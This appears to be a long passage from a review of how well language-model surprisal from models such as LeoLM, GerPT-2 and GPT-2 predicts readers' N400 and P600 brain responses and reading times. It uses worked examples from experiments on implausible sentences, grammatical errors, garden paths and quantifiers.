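*The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2023) reports the tourist experiment, which had 30 readers. They first read a short passage about a tourist with a heavy suitcase at an airport check-in, which repeated the words "tourist" and "suitcase". They then read that the woman at the desk dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. "Weighed" brings the suitcase to mind as a plausible alternative, but "signed" does not bring any plausible alternative to mind. Neither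 verb produced a reliable N400 effect, which counts against Kim and Osterhout's account. The P600 rose step by step as the sentences became less plausible.

Repeating a word several times may reduce its N400 so much that any effect of implausibility would be hard to detect. The tourist result is therefore better evidence that strong priming can hide an effect of expectancy than that ordinary reading works this way. The "weighed" sentences also produced an early negative wave, which the researchers attribute to readers expecting "suitcase", but whether this wave is separate from the N400 is open to interpretation.

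### How surprisal becomes a predicted brain wave

Krieger and colleagues used three German models. LeoLM has 13 billion weights and learned from 595 gigabytes of German text. GerPT-2 large has 876 million weights and GerPT-2 has 176 million, and both learned from the same 18 gigabytes. All three started from the weights of English models and are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

To compare the models with readers, the researchers used regression-based ERPs. These are averages of the voltages that an equation predicts, not of the recorded ones. For every reader, every electrode and every moment after the word appeared, Krieger and colleagues fitted a separate equation:

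voltage = β₀ + β₁ × surprisal + error

The equation doesn't include the experimental condition. It predicts a voltage for each trial, and the researchers then average these predictions by condition so they can compare the predicted and recorded waves in each one.

Suppose that "menu" has an average surprisal of 4 bits after John enters the restaurant, 7 after he leaves it and 12 after he enters the apartment. If β₁ is −0.25 microvolts per bit at 400 milliseconds, the predicted voltages in the leaving and apartment conditions are 0.75 and 2 microvolts below that in the entering condition. If β₁ is +0.1 at 800 milliseconds, they are 0.3 and 0.8 microvolts above it. Surprisal can therefore predict a negative wave followed by a positive one, but the leaving condition will always fall three-eighths of the way from the entering condition to the apartment condition. In the recordings, the leaving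 condition is level with the entering condition in the N400 and close to the apartment condition in the corrected P600. No single set of surprisals can produce both patterns, so a model that fits one component of this experiment perfectly must fail on the other.

Researchers more often test only whether surprisal helps to predict the average voltage in a time window. Krieger and colleagues ran this test too, from 300 to 500 milliseconds for the N400 and from 600 to 1,000 for the P600. Surprisal was significant for every model in every experiment and both windows, except for GerPT-2 for the N400 in the tourist experiment (p = 0.68). By this test alone, surprisal seems to explain both components.

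### Leaving a restaurant and opening the menu

LeoLM gave "menu" a noticeably higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant than when he had entered it. The regression therefore predicted a larger N400 after "left", but readers did not show one. GerPT-2 gave almost the same surprisal in both cases, so its predicted waves matched the recordings. GerPT-2 large fell in between.

If the N400 were the standard, the smallest model, GerPT-2, would be the most human-like. Krieger and colleagues argue that it matches the N400 for the wrong reason. Its surprisal follows association, because "restaurant" makes "menu" likely whether John is entering or leaving. LeoLM's surprisal follows people's judgements of plausibility, as a good predictor's should. *On the limits of LLM Surprisal as functional explanation of ERPs* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same contrast between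 LeoLM and a different German GPT-2 with 124 million weights, so the pattern isn't specific to GerPT-2.

This is the clearest example of a better predictor matching the N400 less well, but it depends on the absence of an effect in 26 people. The size of the effect to look for is also uncertain. Converted to surprisal, the cloze probabilities of "menu" are about 1.4 bits after entering the restaurant, 2.9 after leaving it and 7.0 after entering the apartment. Leaving adds only 1.5 bits, and the apartment adds another 4. Even an N400 that followed surprisal exactly would then change much less between the two restaurant sentences than between either of them and the apartment sentence. (These figures come from average cloze probabilities, and the plausibility ratings show a much wider gap between entering and leaving.)

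A later experiment, reported in *Does the N400 Also Reflect Semantic Integration?* (Lizar, Perfetti and colleagues, 2025), did find an effect. The researchers suspected that readers could too easily overlook or mentally correct a one-word difference, such as "left" for "entered", so they changed several words between the consistent and inconsistent versions of each story. They kept a related word in the first sentence of every story. The inconsistent stories produced both a larger N400 and a P600. The longer changes may have altered the associations slightly, although the researchers tried to keep the other words neutral.

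Retrieval-Integration theory can accommodate this result because it allows expectancy to make retrieval easier. The result is more of a problem for the claim that a good predictor must disagree with the N400 in such sentences. With clearer materials, the N400 effect that LeoLM's surprisal predicted might appear.

### Whether surprisal fits the P600 better

If the P600 is the better measure of expectation, a good model's surprisal should reproduce it. In the axe experiment, the surprisal of the two larger models correctly predicted a larger P600 to "axe" after "ate" than after "sharpened". But it also predicted a small effect of association after "ate", which readers did not show. GerPT-2 predicted hardly any P600 differences.

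In the tourist experiment, all three models gave "tourist" a higher surprisal after "weighed" and "signed" than after "dismissed". They predicted a P600 effect of implausibility but not its gradual increase, because surprisal differed little between "weighed" and "signed". LeoLM's average surprisal was higher after "weighed" than after "signed", the opposite of people's plausibility ratings. The two larger models also predicted an N400 effect that didn't occur.

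The restaurant experiment requires a correction first. The voltage at the scalp is the sum of everything active at that moment, so a long-lasting N400 can hide a P600. Suppose that the difficulty of fitting "menu" into the apartment story adds 2 microvolts at 800 milliseconds, while the N400 to an unrelated word still subtracts 2. The recording then shows no difference, although both processes are at work. To separate them, Krieger and colleagues followed earlier work by Brouwer and colleagues and fitted the voltages with two ratings:

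voltage = β₀ + β₁ × plausibility + β₂ × association + error

They then recalculated the voltages with association set to its average value for every trial, which left only the differences due to plausibility. After this correction, "menu" produced a P600 both when John had left the restaurant and when he had entered the apartment. None of the models' surprisals reproduced this adequately. LeoLM's came closest, with a very slight increase for the apartment.

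The correction is reasonable if the two influences simply add together. But it also removes any effect that association has on the P600 itself, so the corrected data can't show that the P600 is independent of association. The evidence for that independence comes from the axe experiment.

Krieger and colleagues suggest that the models fit the P600 poorly because their surprisal still partly reflects association and because they may not have learned enough about everyday events, such as when people read menus. The researchers expect stronger models to do better. In the usual test of overall fit, LeoLM fit the P600 best of the three models in the axe and restaurant experiments, but GerPT-2 fit it best in the tourist experiment. With only three models, this is weak evidence of a trend. For these models, using the P600 instead of the N400 removes some mismatches but introduces others.

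The P600 also fails to appear for some words that readers clearly don't expect. Li and Futrell summarize experiments by Trevor Brothers and colleagues in which people read "James unlocked the", followed by "door", "laptop" or "gardener". "Laptop", which is plausible but unexpected, produced an N400 effect without a P600. "Gardener", which is implausible, did the same when the sentence stood alone, but produced both when two more sentences came first. Overlap between the two components could explain the missing P600s. If so, researchers can't measure expectancy directly from the P600, and they would need to correct for the overlap before using it to judge a language model.

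### Splitting surprisal between the two components

Li and Futrell divide surprisal between the N400 and the P600. They propose that readers first form a quick, shallow interpretation that combines what they expected with part of what is on the page. For example, readers who see that a storyteller turned an incident into "an amusing antidote" may briefly take the last word to be "anecdote". In this account, the N400 reflects the effort of reaching the shallow interpretation, and the P600 reflects the further effort of getting from there to the actual word.

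Let x be the word on the page, w a possible interpretation of it, and p₀(w) the probability of w before the reader sees x. The shallow interpretation is a set of probabilities:

p_λ(w) ∝ p₀(w) × e^(−λ d(w, x))

Here d(w, x) is the distance between w and the actual word, and λ controls the depth of processing. At λ = 0 the reader ignores the page and keeps the original expectations. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the actual word. The two parts of surprisal are then

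shallow surprisal = Σ p_λ(w) × log [p_λ(w) / p₀(w)]

deep surprisal = −log p₀(x) − shallow surprisal

The first formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shallow interpretation has moved from the reader's expectations. The shallow and deep parts add up to ordinary surprisal. Li and Futrell predict an N400 proportional to the shallow part and a P600 proportional to the deep part.

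"The hearty meal was devouring" shows how this works. Suppose that only two interpretations are possible, "devoured" with a prior probability of 15/16 and "devouring" with 1/16. The surprisal of "devouring" is 4 bits. Changing one word into the other takes three letter edits, and a small difference in meaning brings the distance to about 3.4. With λ = 0.8, the formula multiplies the weight of "devoured" by e^(−2.7), or about 1/15. Both interpretations now have the same weight, 1/16, so each gets a probability of one half:

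shallow surprisal = ½ log₂(½ ÷ 15/16) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 1/16) ≈ 1.0 bit

The remaining 3 bits are deep surprisal, so the predicted response is a small N400 and a large P600. In "The dusty tabletop was devouring", plausible verbs such as "wiped" look and mean something quite different from "devouring". Their weights therefore shrink almost to zero, the shallow interpretation becomes "devouring", and nearly all the surprisal is shallow.

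Li and Futrell took p₀ from GPT-2. They calculated distance as the number of letter edits plus eight times the difference between the words' GPT-2 embeddings. Because they could not list every possible interpretation, they used GPT-3 to generate ten corrections of each sentence and calculated the probabilities within that set. The table gives averages over all of Kim and Osterhout's sentences of each type, in natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits.

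| Sentence | Shallow surprisal | Deep surprisal | GPT-2's own surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hearty meal was devoured | 0.33 | 0.18 | 5.76 |
| The hearty meal was devouring | 1.52 | 1.74 | 8.72 |
| The dusty tabletop was devouring | 4.56 | 0.33 | 9.42 |

GPT-2's own surprisal barely distinguishes the two "devouring" sentences, but the shallow part separates them clearly, as the N400 does. It doesn't make the N400 effect for the meal sentence disappear, since 1.52 is well above 0.33. That agrees with the other signs that this effect is small rather than absent. (The two parts add up to less than GPT-2's surprisal because the calculation considers only the proposed interpretations.)

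The method reproduced the main pattern in most of the other experiments that Li and Futrell simulated. After "The student is going to the library to borrow a", the word "hook" had about the same shallow surprisal as "page" (6.19 and 6.18) but much more deep surprisal (0.93 and 0.06), because it looks like "book". Readers likewise showed a P600 for "hook" but not for "page". The method was less successful when the waitress and the customer swapped roles. Shallow surprisal rose from 0.47 to 1.48, so the method predicted an N400 effect that readers did not show.

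Li and Futrell also analyzed three experiments trial by trial. The table gives t-values, where values farther from zero are stronger evidence and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. The expected direction is negative for the N400 and positive for the P600.

| Change to the sentences | Shallow surprisal, N400 | Whole surprisal, N400 | Deep surprisal, P600 | Whole surprisal, P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles reversed or a noun replaced | −2.17* | −2.10* | 2.14* | 1.54 |
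| Nouns swapped across clauses or a noun replaced | −2.60* | −1.80 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Last word wrong in meaning (sometimes a near miss like "antidote") or in grammar | −7.32* | −6.71* | 2.79* | −0.54 |

Splitting surprisal made little difference to the N400 in two of the three experiments. The split seems to matter more for the P600, which whole surprisal never predicted significantly. But the fact that one result is significant and another isn't doesn't establish that the two differ, and deep surprisal also failed to predict the P600 significantly in one experiment.

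Two choices make the simulations look more successful than they would if the predictions had been made in advance. Li and Futrell chose λ for each experiment by looking at the simulated patterns, with values from 0.6 to 2. They also gave GPT-3 the desired answer for sentences in two of the experiments, because their instructions included an example correcting "The hearty meal was devouring" to "devoured" and a similar one correcting "hook" to "book". They report similar results with other ways of generating corrections, which makes the examples less worrying but doesn't address the choice of λ.

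They also found that, for a given surprisal, trials with a larger N400 had a smaller P600, as their equation implies. This is weak support because a slow drift that makes the whole recording more positive shrinks the N400 and enlarges the P600 on the same trial, even if the brain doesn't divide surprisal between them.

The tourist experiment is harder to reconcile with the decomposition. No similar-looking word makes "signed the tourist" plausible, so most of the surprisal should be shallow and the N400 should be large, but readers showed no N400 effect. Retrieval-Integration theory explains this better, though Li and Futrell's method has the advantage of giving numbers for any sentence.

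### Whether a good fit explains comprehension

Other researchers object to using surprisal as an explanation, whichever component it fits. Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, argue that surprisal describes the input very well but doesn't reveal how people understand it. They illustrate this with a Dutch sentence about something lying in the street and a model that predicts each word from the two before it.

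| Subject | Grammatical? | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| a man | yes | 7.1 |
| a goldfish | yes | 15.4 |
| a men | no | 14.9 |
| a goldfishes | no | 21.9 |

"A goldfish" and "a men" have nearly the same surprisal, but a reader understands the first immediately and has to repair the second. A stronger model would give different surprisal values, but they would still not show why a word was unlikely.

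Slaats and Martin also trained small recurrent networks on ordinary film subtitles and on the same subtitles with the words of each sentence scrambled. Average surprisal was 6.42 bits with the intact sentences and 7.00 with the scrambled ones, so word order mattered. But the two networks' surprisals correlated at 0.91, presumably because both reflected word frequency. A correlation between surprisal and brain activity could therefore be due largely to word frequency and only slightly to sentence structure. This is a reasonable concern about small networks and analyses that don't control for frequency. It applies less to GPT-3, whose surprisal improved predictions of the N400 that already included frequency.

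More generally, they argue that prediction isn't understanding. A visitor to a foreign country who passes the same three-word sign every day can soon predict the third word from the first two without knowing what any of them means. Slaats and Martin accept that people use probabilities. They suggest that readers treat a surprising word as a clue, for example that a new phrase has begun, and that other processes build the meaning.

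Buxó-Lugo and colleagues add that a good fit doesn't identify what the language model is doing. They took each model's ten best guesses at every layer and counted how many were real words. In Pythia, the share of real words started very low and rose to a plateau. In RoBERTa, it fell in the middle layers and then recovered, and in GPT-2 it stayed fairly high until a dip just before the end. Models with similar final probabilities had reached them in different ways, so anyone who claims that the brain predicts as a language model does would have to specify which model and which of its steps they mean.

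They also object to treating reading times and the N400 as interchangeable signs of effort, and describe an error that shows how little a good fit can prove. The reading times in the widely used Natural Stories Corpus were misaligned with the words by one position, yet researchers had reported that surprisal predicted them successfully. The misalignment is less serious than it seems because readers often slow down only after the difficult word. In the axe experiment's follow-up on reading times, for example, the effects appeared in the regions after "axe". Still, no one had noticed from the fit alone that the times were matched to the wrong words.

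### Why surprisal can fit the N400 overall and still fail

Defenders of surprisal can reply that it predicts the N400 in many data sets, including Krieger and colleagues' own. That is true, and it is compatible with the failures. Suppose that surprisal varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 4 bits, and that each bit adds 0.3 microvolts to the N400. Now suppose that an experimental change, such as "left" for "entered", adds 2 bits on half of the trials and has no effect on the N400. The variance between words is 16 and the change adds only 1, so the best-fitting line has a slope of

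0.3 × 16 / (16 + 1) ≈ 0.28 microvolts per bit

The slope hardly changes and the overall fit remains good, but the line predicts an N400 difference of about 0.56 microvolts between the two conditions, where there is none. In the restaurant experiment, the apartment sentences improve the fit in a similar way, because "menu" had both a high surprisal and a large N400 in those sentences.

In ordinary text, association and expectancy usually go together, so the problem shows up on even fewer words. Krieger and colleagues suggest that surprisal and the N400 may correlate in such text because the models are sensitive to association. If that were the main reason, models that predict words better should fit the N400 worse. But GPT-3 fitted it better than weaker models in *So Cloze yet So Far*, and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites a paper whose title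 states that better language models better model the N400. The N400 therefore seems to reflect a good deal of expectancy in ordinary reading, as it did in the axe experiment, and to fail to reflect it mainly when the context strongly primes a word that doesn't fit.

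## Why models react more than the N400 to grammatical errors

In "The murder had been witnessing", the verb fits the topic but has the wrong ending. Its surprisal is much higher than its small N400 would suggest, and a few other grammatical errors show a similar mismatch. There are four possible explanations. Language models may lack a shallow process that responds to related meanings regardless of grammar. Readers may respond to the error later, in the P600. They may often fail to notice it. Or the N400 may level off for very unlikely words, so that it hardly changes when a word becomes even less likely. More than one explanation could be true, but they predict mismatches in different sentences, so they can be tested.

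### A missing sense of relatedness

If models lack the shallow semantic processing that Michaelov and Bergen proposed adding, surprisal should rise too much whenever a change disrupts the event a sentence describes but leaves its words related in meaning. Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of change, using sentences from two published ERP experiments.

| Change | Plausible | Implausible | N400 effect in readers | Surprisal effect in models |
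|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced (120 pairs) | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | clear | larger than for swapped roles |
| Roles swapped (120 pairs) | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | little or none | smallest |
| Verb form changed (96 pairs) | the hearty meal was devoured | the hearty meal was devouring | little or none | by far the largest |

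They used three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa, with between 110 and 774 million weights. For each pair of sentences, they calculated the surprisal effect, which is the verb's surprisal in the implausible version minus its surprisal in the plausible one. An effect near zero means the change made little or no difference to the prediction.

Replacing a noun affected the models more than swapping the roles did, which is also true of the N400. The smallest GPT-2 was not sensitive to swapped roles. These models therefore already resemble a reader who relies on which words go together. They differed from the N400 only on the verb forms, which had by far the largest effect in every model. In Li and Futrell's calculations with GPT-2, verbs like "devouring" were on average about 19 times less likely than verbs like "devoured".

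The surprisal effect measures something different in these sentences. In the other two conditions, the verb stays the same and the words before it change. Here, the words before the verb stay the same and the verb itself changes. The probability of "devouring" is the probability that some form of "devour" comes next, multiplied by the probability of the "-ing" form given that verb. The same goes for "devoured", so the probability of the verb cancels out:

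surprisal effect = log₂ [P(-ed | context, "devour") / P(-ing | context, "devour")]

If the model makes "-ed" 256 times as likely as "-ing", the effect is 8 bits. It would still be 8 bits if the model made every form of "devour" a thousand times less likely. A large effect therefore shows that the model has learned which ending English requires, but it doesn't show how closely the model relates meals to eating.

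Another comparison by Lee and colleagues tests that relation more directly. Replacing "the hungry boys" with "the dusty tabletops" before "were devouring" keeps the verb and its ending the same. This raised surprisal much more than changing the verb form did, and readers' brains also respond to such a replacement immediately. The models seem sensitive to related meanings, but their next-word probabilities combine this with a strong sensitivity to endings.

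Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may represent "devouring" and "devoured" as separate vocabulary items, unlike people, who treat them as forms of one verb. Storing the stem and the ending separately would not remove the mismatch, because the model would still have to predict the ending, and the ending's surprisal would count toward the total. Adding up the probabilities of all the verb's forms does remove it, but this changes the measure researchers compare with the N400 and leaves the model unchanged.

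For BERT and RoBERTa, the words after the verb may have made the effect larger. The implausible sentence continues with "by the kids", which strongly suggests "devoured". These models use that phrase, but readers had not yet seen it when the verb appeared. The later words can't be the main cause, since GPT-2 uses only the preceding words and showed the same pattern.

Because the N400 is small for both swapped roles and changed verb forms, Lee and colleagues also infer that people handle the two in the same way, using an abstract representation of roles, and that the models do not. The models clearly treat the two changes differently, but the evidence that people treat them alike is thin. It consists of two weak or absent effects, found in different experiments with different readers, and each could arise because the words in the sentence are related.

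### A later or different brain response

Grammatical errors often produce a P600, a different brain response from the N400. *Differential Task Effects on N400 and P600* lists errors of agreement, word order and phrase structure among the common triggers. One of the errors that Li and Futrell simulated, "an amusing anecdotes", produced a P600 without an N400 effect. The brain can therefore register an error without an N400 effect, and comparing models with the N400 alone leaves out much of the brain's response.

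The response isn't always late, though. *Distinguishing Neurocognitive Processes Reflected by P600 Effects* describes an experiment in which the last word of a sentence had the wrong ending. Before the P600, the word produced a negative wave called the left anterior negativity. This wave peaks at about 400 milliseconds, like the N400, but it typically appears toward the front of the head, whereas the N400 is usually largest over the middle and back. The brain can therefore register a wrong ending about as early as an odd meaning. An experimenter who averages only the electrodes where the N400 is strongest may miss this early response to the ending.

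The response also depends on who makes the error. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment by Hanulíková and colleagues, who played Dutch sentences to native listeners. Grammatical errors produced a P600 when the speaker was a native Dutch speaker, but not when the speaker was Turkish and had learned Dutch as a second language. Nonsensical phrases such as "a thick evening", where listeners expected "a thick blanket", produced N400s of similar size for both speakers. In another experiment, grammatical gender errors typical of accented speakers produced an N400 instead of a P600. Number errors, which are less typical, produced a later P600 than usual.

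A model that receives only the words must give an error the same surprisal whoever makes it, so no fixed rule for converting surprisal into a brain response could match the responses to both speakers. The gender errors also show that the N400 sometimes responds to grammatical errors, so the rule that errors of meaning affect the N400 and errors of grammar affect the P600 has exceptions.

The P600 is a good reason not to treat a small N400 as evidence that readers had no expectation about grammar. But it doesn't explain why the N400 is small, because a word can produce both responses. Li and Futrell try to explain this by dividing surprisal into shallow and deep parts and assuming that readers briefly replace the error with something more plausible. How well this works depends on finding the right replacement. For "The victim reported the robbery markets", which lacks a "to" and has an odd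 final noun, GPT-3 proposed "masterminds" as the last word instead of restoring the "to". Li and Futrell think such replacements may explain why their method predicted too small a P600 for these double errors.

### Errors that readers miss

Readers may also respond little to an error because they haven't noticed it. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, tracked students' eyes as they read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication". The verb should agree with "editor", but the plural "magazines" just before it makes "are" seem acceptable. In the correct version, the subject was "editors".

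The students answered an ordinary comprehension question after most sentences in the experiments, but after the critical ones they had to say whether anything was wrong. They did not know which kind of question would follow, so they had little reason to look for errors. The second experiment added errors that were more obvious, such as "The driveway were slick", which readers rejected 82% of the time.

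| | Experiment 1 (77 readers) | Experiment 2 (69 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error that readers rejected | 21.7% | 35.5% |
| Correct sentences that readers rejected | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Extra reading time for errors that readers rejected, compared with errors they accepted | 746 ms | 792 ms |
| Extra reading time for errors that readers accepted, compared with correct sentences | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

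The slowdown seems to have begun with the error itself. When readers first reached the noun before the verb, they spent about as long on it whether or not they went on to reject the sentence. If slow, careful reading had led them to notice the error, they would probably have spent longer on that noun in the sentences they rejected.

Errors that readers accepted had one small effect, which was to add about 31 milliseconds to the total time they spent on the verb and the next word. Staub and colleagues asked whether surprisal could explain it. They used GRNN, one of the two recurrent networks in Michaelov and Bergen's comparison. It gave the verb an average surprisal of 5.6 bits after a singular subject and 2.5 after a plural one, a difference of 3.1 bits. In the other sentences of the experiments, each extra bit added about 8.0 milliseconds to the time on a word and 4.6 to the time on the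 word after it. The predicted cost is then

- on the verb: 3.1 × 8.0 ≈ 25 ms
- on the next word: 3.1 × 4.6 ≈ 14 ms

The observed slowdown of 31 milliseconds is between the predicted slowdown for the verb alone and the 39 milliseconds predicted for both words. The estimates are uncertain, but they show no sign that missed errors slow readers more than surprisal predicts. Noticed errors slow readers far more. If readers reject about 22% of the errors and spend 746 milliseconds longer on those sentences, the average slowdown over all the errors is about 160 milliseconds, roughly four times what surprisal predicts. This average is not typical of either noticed or missed errors.

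Staub and colleagues collected behavioural data and did not record ERPs, so their experiments don't show whether a missed error changes the N400. If missed errors leave the N400 unchanged, averaging many of them with a few noticed ones would make the N400 effect look small. But missed errors should also shrink the P600. The "devouring" sentences produced a strong P600, and Kim and Osterhout's readers accepted them only 2% of the time, so inattention can't explain the best-known mismatch.

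This explanation is also doubtful for "The chef entrusted the recipe relatives". In Staub and colleagues' first experiment, readers rejected 70.3% of sentences with a similar omission, such as one in which Tom "tossed the ball his dog". They may have rejected them because of the literal meaning, in which Tom throws the dog to the ball, but they did notice that something was wrong.

How often readers notice an error also depends on the task. When Staub and colleagues showed 28 of the students one of the agreement errors on paper and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 correctly said it wasn't. ERP experiments that ask for a judgement after every sentence probably make readers more alert than ordinary reading does. So missed errors are more likely to matter for subtle agreement errors in natural reading than for the sentences in which researchers first found the mismatch.

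### A response that levels off

The N400 seems to grow more slowly as surprisal rises, roughly as surprisal to the power 0.6. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* estimated this by comparing powers across 37 language models and six data sets. The best-fitting power was between 0.4 and 0.6 in four data sets and 1 (a straight line) in the other two.

An invented example based on the recipe sentences shows what this could explain. In it, the increase in the N400, in microvolts, equals surprisal raised to the power 0.6.

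| Ending of "The chef entrusted the recipe …" | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal^0.6 | Increase in the N400 over the row above (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| to relatives | 6 | 2.93 | |
| to carrots | 16 | 5.28 | 2.35 |
| carrots | 19 | 5.85 | 0.57 |

A straight line that gave the same 2.35 microvolts for the first step would give 0.70 for the second, whereas the curve gives 0.57, about a fifth less. If the second difference varies between readers with a standard deviation of 1.5 microvolts, an experiment with 32 readers has about a 73% chance of detecting a difference of 0.70 microvolts and about a 55% chance of detecting one of 0.57. Levelling off could therefore help explain why "carrots" produced similar N400s with and without "to", even though the surprisals differed.

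The curve flattens but never stops rising, so by itself it predicts a smaller difference rather than none. Even a power of 0.4, scaled to give the same first step, would leave a second step of about 0.5 microvolts. Exactly equal N400s would require a ceiling, which is plausible because a broken expectation doesn't increase the N400. The six data sets are not well suited to finding one because they compare expected words with unexpected words, not with grammatical errors.

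The small N400 to "The murder had been witnessing" can't be explained by the N400 levelling off at high surprisal. In Li and Futrell's average GPT-2 surprisals for this set of sentences, the related anomaly ("The hearty meal was devouring") is 81% of the way from the normal verb to the unrelated anomaly ("The dusty tabletop was devouring"). Raising the averages to the power 0.6, to imitate levelling off, changes this only to 82%. In readers, the N400 to the related anomaly is close to the N400 to the normal verb.

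No other curve that levels off would fit readers' N400s better, because such a curve is steepest at low surprisals and then flattens. If it is nearly flat between the normal verb and the related anomaly, it must be at least as flat between the related anomaly and the unrelated one. But the N400s grew mainly between the two anomalies. Explaining that requires either a second influence on the N400, such as the relation between "murder" and "witness", or a measure of surprisal that ignores the verb's ending.

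### When errors of meaning raise surprisal more

Language models penalize wrong verb forms more than odd meaning, but they penalize some other grammatical errors less. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) started with 50 normal sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and gave each four other endings.

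| Ending | Type |
|---|---|
| cold beer | normal but less frequent |
| water cold | ungrammatical |
| cold tears | grammatical but odd in practice |
| cold laptops | grammatical but odd in meaning |

Leivada and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each whole sentence in eight models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, from the Pythia, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo families. Most of these are much larger than the models Lee and colleagues tested, though still weaker than the best of 2026. All eight gave endings like "cold laptops" a higher surprisal than endings like "water cold". In seven, "cold tears" and "water cold" did not differ significantly, and in the eighth, a DeepSeek model, "cold tears" had the higher surprisal. They conclude that a low probability is not a reliable sign of bad grammar, since several other kinds of oddity lower it just as much.

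The N400 also tends to be larger for errors of meaning than for errors of grammar, so the models' ordering is roughly the human one. That doesn't rule out over-prediction, which depends on relative size. In every model, reversing the two words raised surprisal by more than 7.87 units over the less frequent ending. Endings like "cold laptops" raised it further, by at most 4.75 units. The reversal therefore had at least

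7.87 / (7.87 + 4.75) ≈ 62%

of the effect of the odd meaning. If its N400 effect turned out to be less than 62% as large as that of "laptops", the models would still be over-predicting it, at least on a straight-line relationship. Leivada and colleagues did not collect human responses to these sentences, so this remains untested.

Reversing two words is also a different sort of error from using a wrong verb ending. "Water" is very likely after "a glass of", so only "cold" is out of place, and the surprisal of the whole sentence combines that of both words. "Laptops" is unlikely after "a glass of cold" in both form and topic. In the "devouring" sentences, the topic makes the verb likely and only the ending makes it improbable. Results for one of these errors may not hold for the others.

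### When surprisal is too low

Garden-path sentences lead readers to assume a grammatical structure that a later word rules out. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb. The word "was" makes sense only if someone has fed lamb to the girl, as in "The girl who was fed the lamb". The sentence is grammatical, but "was" looks like an error to a reader who has settled on the first structure.

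*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses reading times from 2,000 people who pressed a key to reveal each word. In sentences like this one, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than when "who was" had made the structure clear. GPT-2's surprisal for these words was about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds, so surprisal predicts a slowdown of only about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times smaller than the one measured.

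One possible reason is that a language model can keep more interpretations open than a person can. The probability of the next word is then an average over possible structures s, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(next word) = Σ P(next word | s) × P(s)

Suppose that "was" has a probability of 0.001 if the girl is doing the feeding and 0.1 if she is being fed, and that the model gives the second structure a 5% chance. The average probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006, which is a surprisal of 7.4 bits. If the model had dropped the second structure, it would be 10 bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the extra 2.6 bits would add only about 5 milliseconds.

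Timkey and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They trained 20 networks to predict words together with the grammatical structure of the sentence, and varied how many structures each could track at once, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted slowdown was largest when the networks tracked only a few structures, often between 2 and 10, but it was always far smaller than readers' slowdown, even when the researchers removed every structure that would have made "was" acceptable. Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers' slowdown probably includes time spent reanalysing the sentence. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that surprisal is too low because it combines grammatical revision with every other kind of revision in one number.

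Timkey and colleagues also cite their earlier eye-tracking study, in which surprisal accounted for the slowdown when readers kept going but greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread. The agreement errors studied by Staub and colleagues show much the same pattern. In both cases, surprisal estimates reasonably well how difficult an unlikely word is to process, but it misses the difficulty caused by discovering that something has gone wrong.

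The surprisal of a single word could therefore underpredict reading times and overpredict the N400. Garden-path sentences are a good place to look for this, because the word that reveals their structure often produces a P600. Testing it would require reading times and ERPs for the same sentences, both compared with surprisal from the same model.

Sentences with swapped roles show that how well a model matches people can depend on the human measure. The smallest GPT-2's weak response matches readers' small N400, but it is too weak compared with the words people supply to complete such sentences. The larger models in Lee and colleagues' tests distinguished the two versions better, which brought them closer to people's considered judgements and further from the N400. The type of error also matters. These models reacted weakly to swapped roles and very strongly to a wrong verb ending, while the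 N400 changed little for either. Language models are therefore not always more sensitive to grammar than people are. Their surprisal at a wrong verb ending is too high to match the N400, but their surprisal at an agreement error that readers notice is far too low to match the time readers spend rereading.

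## Whether quantifiers and negation affect predictions as they affect readers

Surprisal rises too much at a wrong verb ending to match the N400, but the two recurrent networks responded too little to "few" and "rarely". "Few" and "most" are quantifiers, words that express how much of a group a statement covers. "Not" raises a similar problem because adding this one word can make a true sentence false.

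### "Few" and "rarely" in readers and in two networks

Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas tested quantifiers in *Quantifiers more or less quantify on-line* (2010). Their first experiment, without quantifiers, found a smaller N400 to typical nouns ("prosecutors accuse defendants") than to atypical ones ("prosecutors accuse sheriffs"). The second began the sentences with "most" or "few", or similar expressions such as "almost all" and "almost no". The third put "often" or "rarely" after "prosecutors" to see whether a quantifier has more effect when it is closer to the noun.

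*Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences* (Freunberger and Nieuwland, 2016) reports that people rated typical nouns as more plausible after words like "most" and atypical nouns as more plausible after words like "few", so they clearly understood the quantifiers in the end. However, atypical nouns still produced a larger N400 than typical nouns after "few" and "rarely", although these words increased the N400 to typical nouns. Urbach and Kutas concluded that readers use only part of a quantifier's meaning by the time they reach the noun.

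Michaelov and Bergen looked for the same weakening in GRNN and JRNN by comparing the surprisal of typical nouns after the two kinds of quantifier.

| Typical nouns compared | N400 in readers | GRNN surprisal | JRNN surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "few" and after "most" | larger after "few" | no significant difference, p = 0.107 | no significant difference, p = 0.249 |
| After "rarely" and after "often" | larger after "rarely" | no significant difference, p = 0.367 | no significant difference, p = 0.283 |

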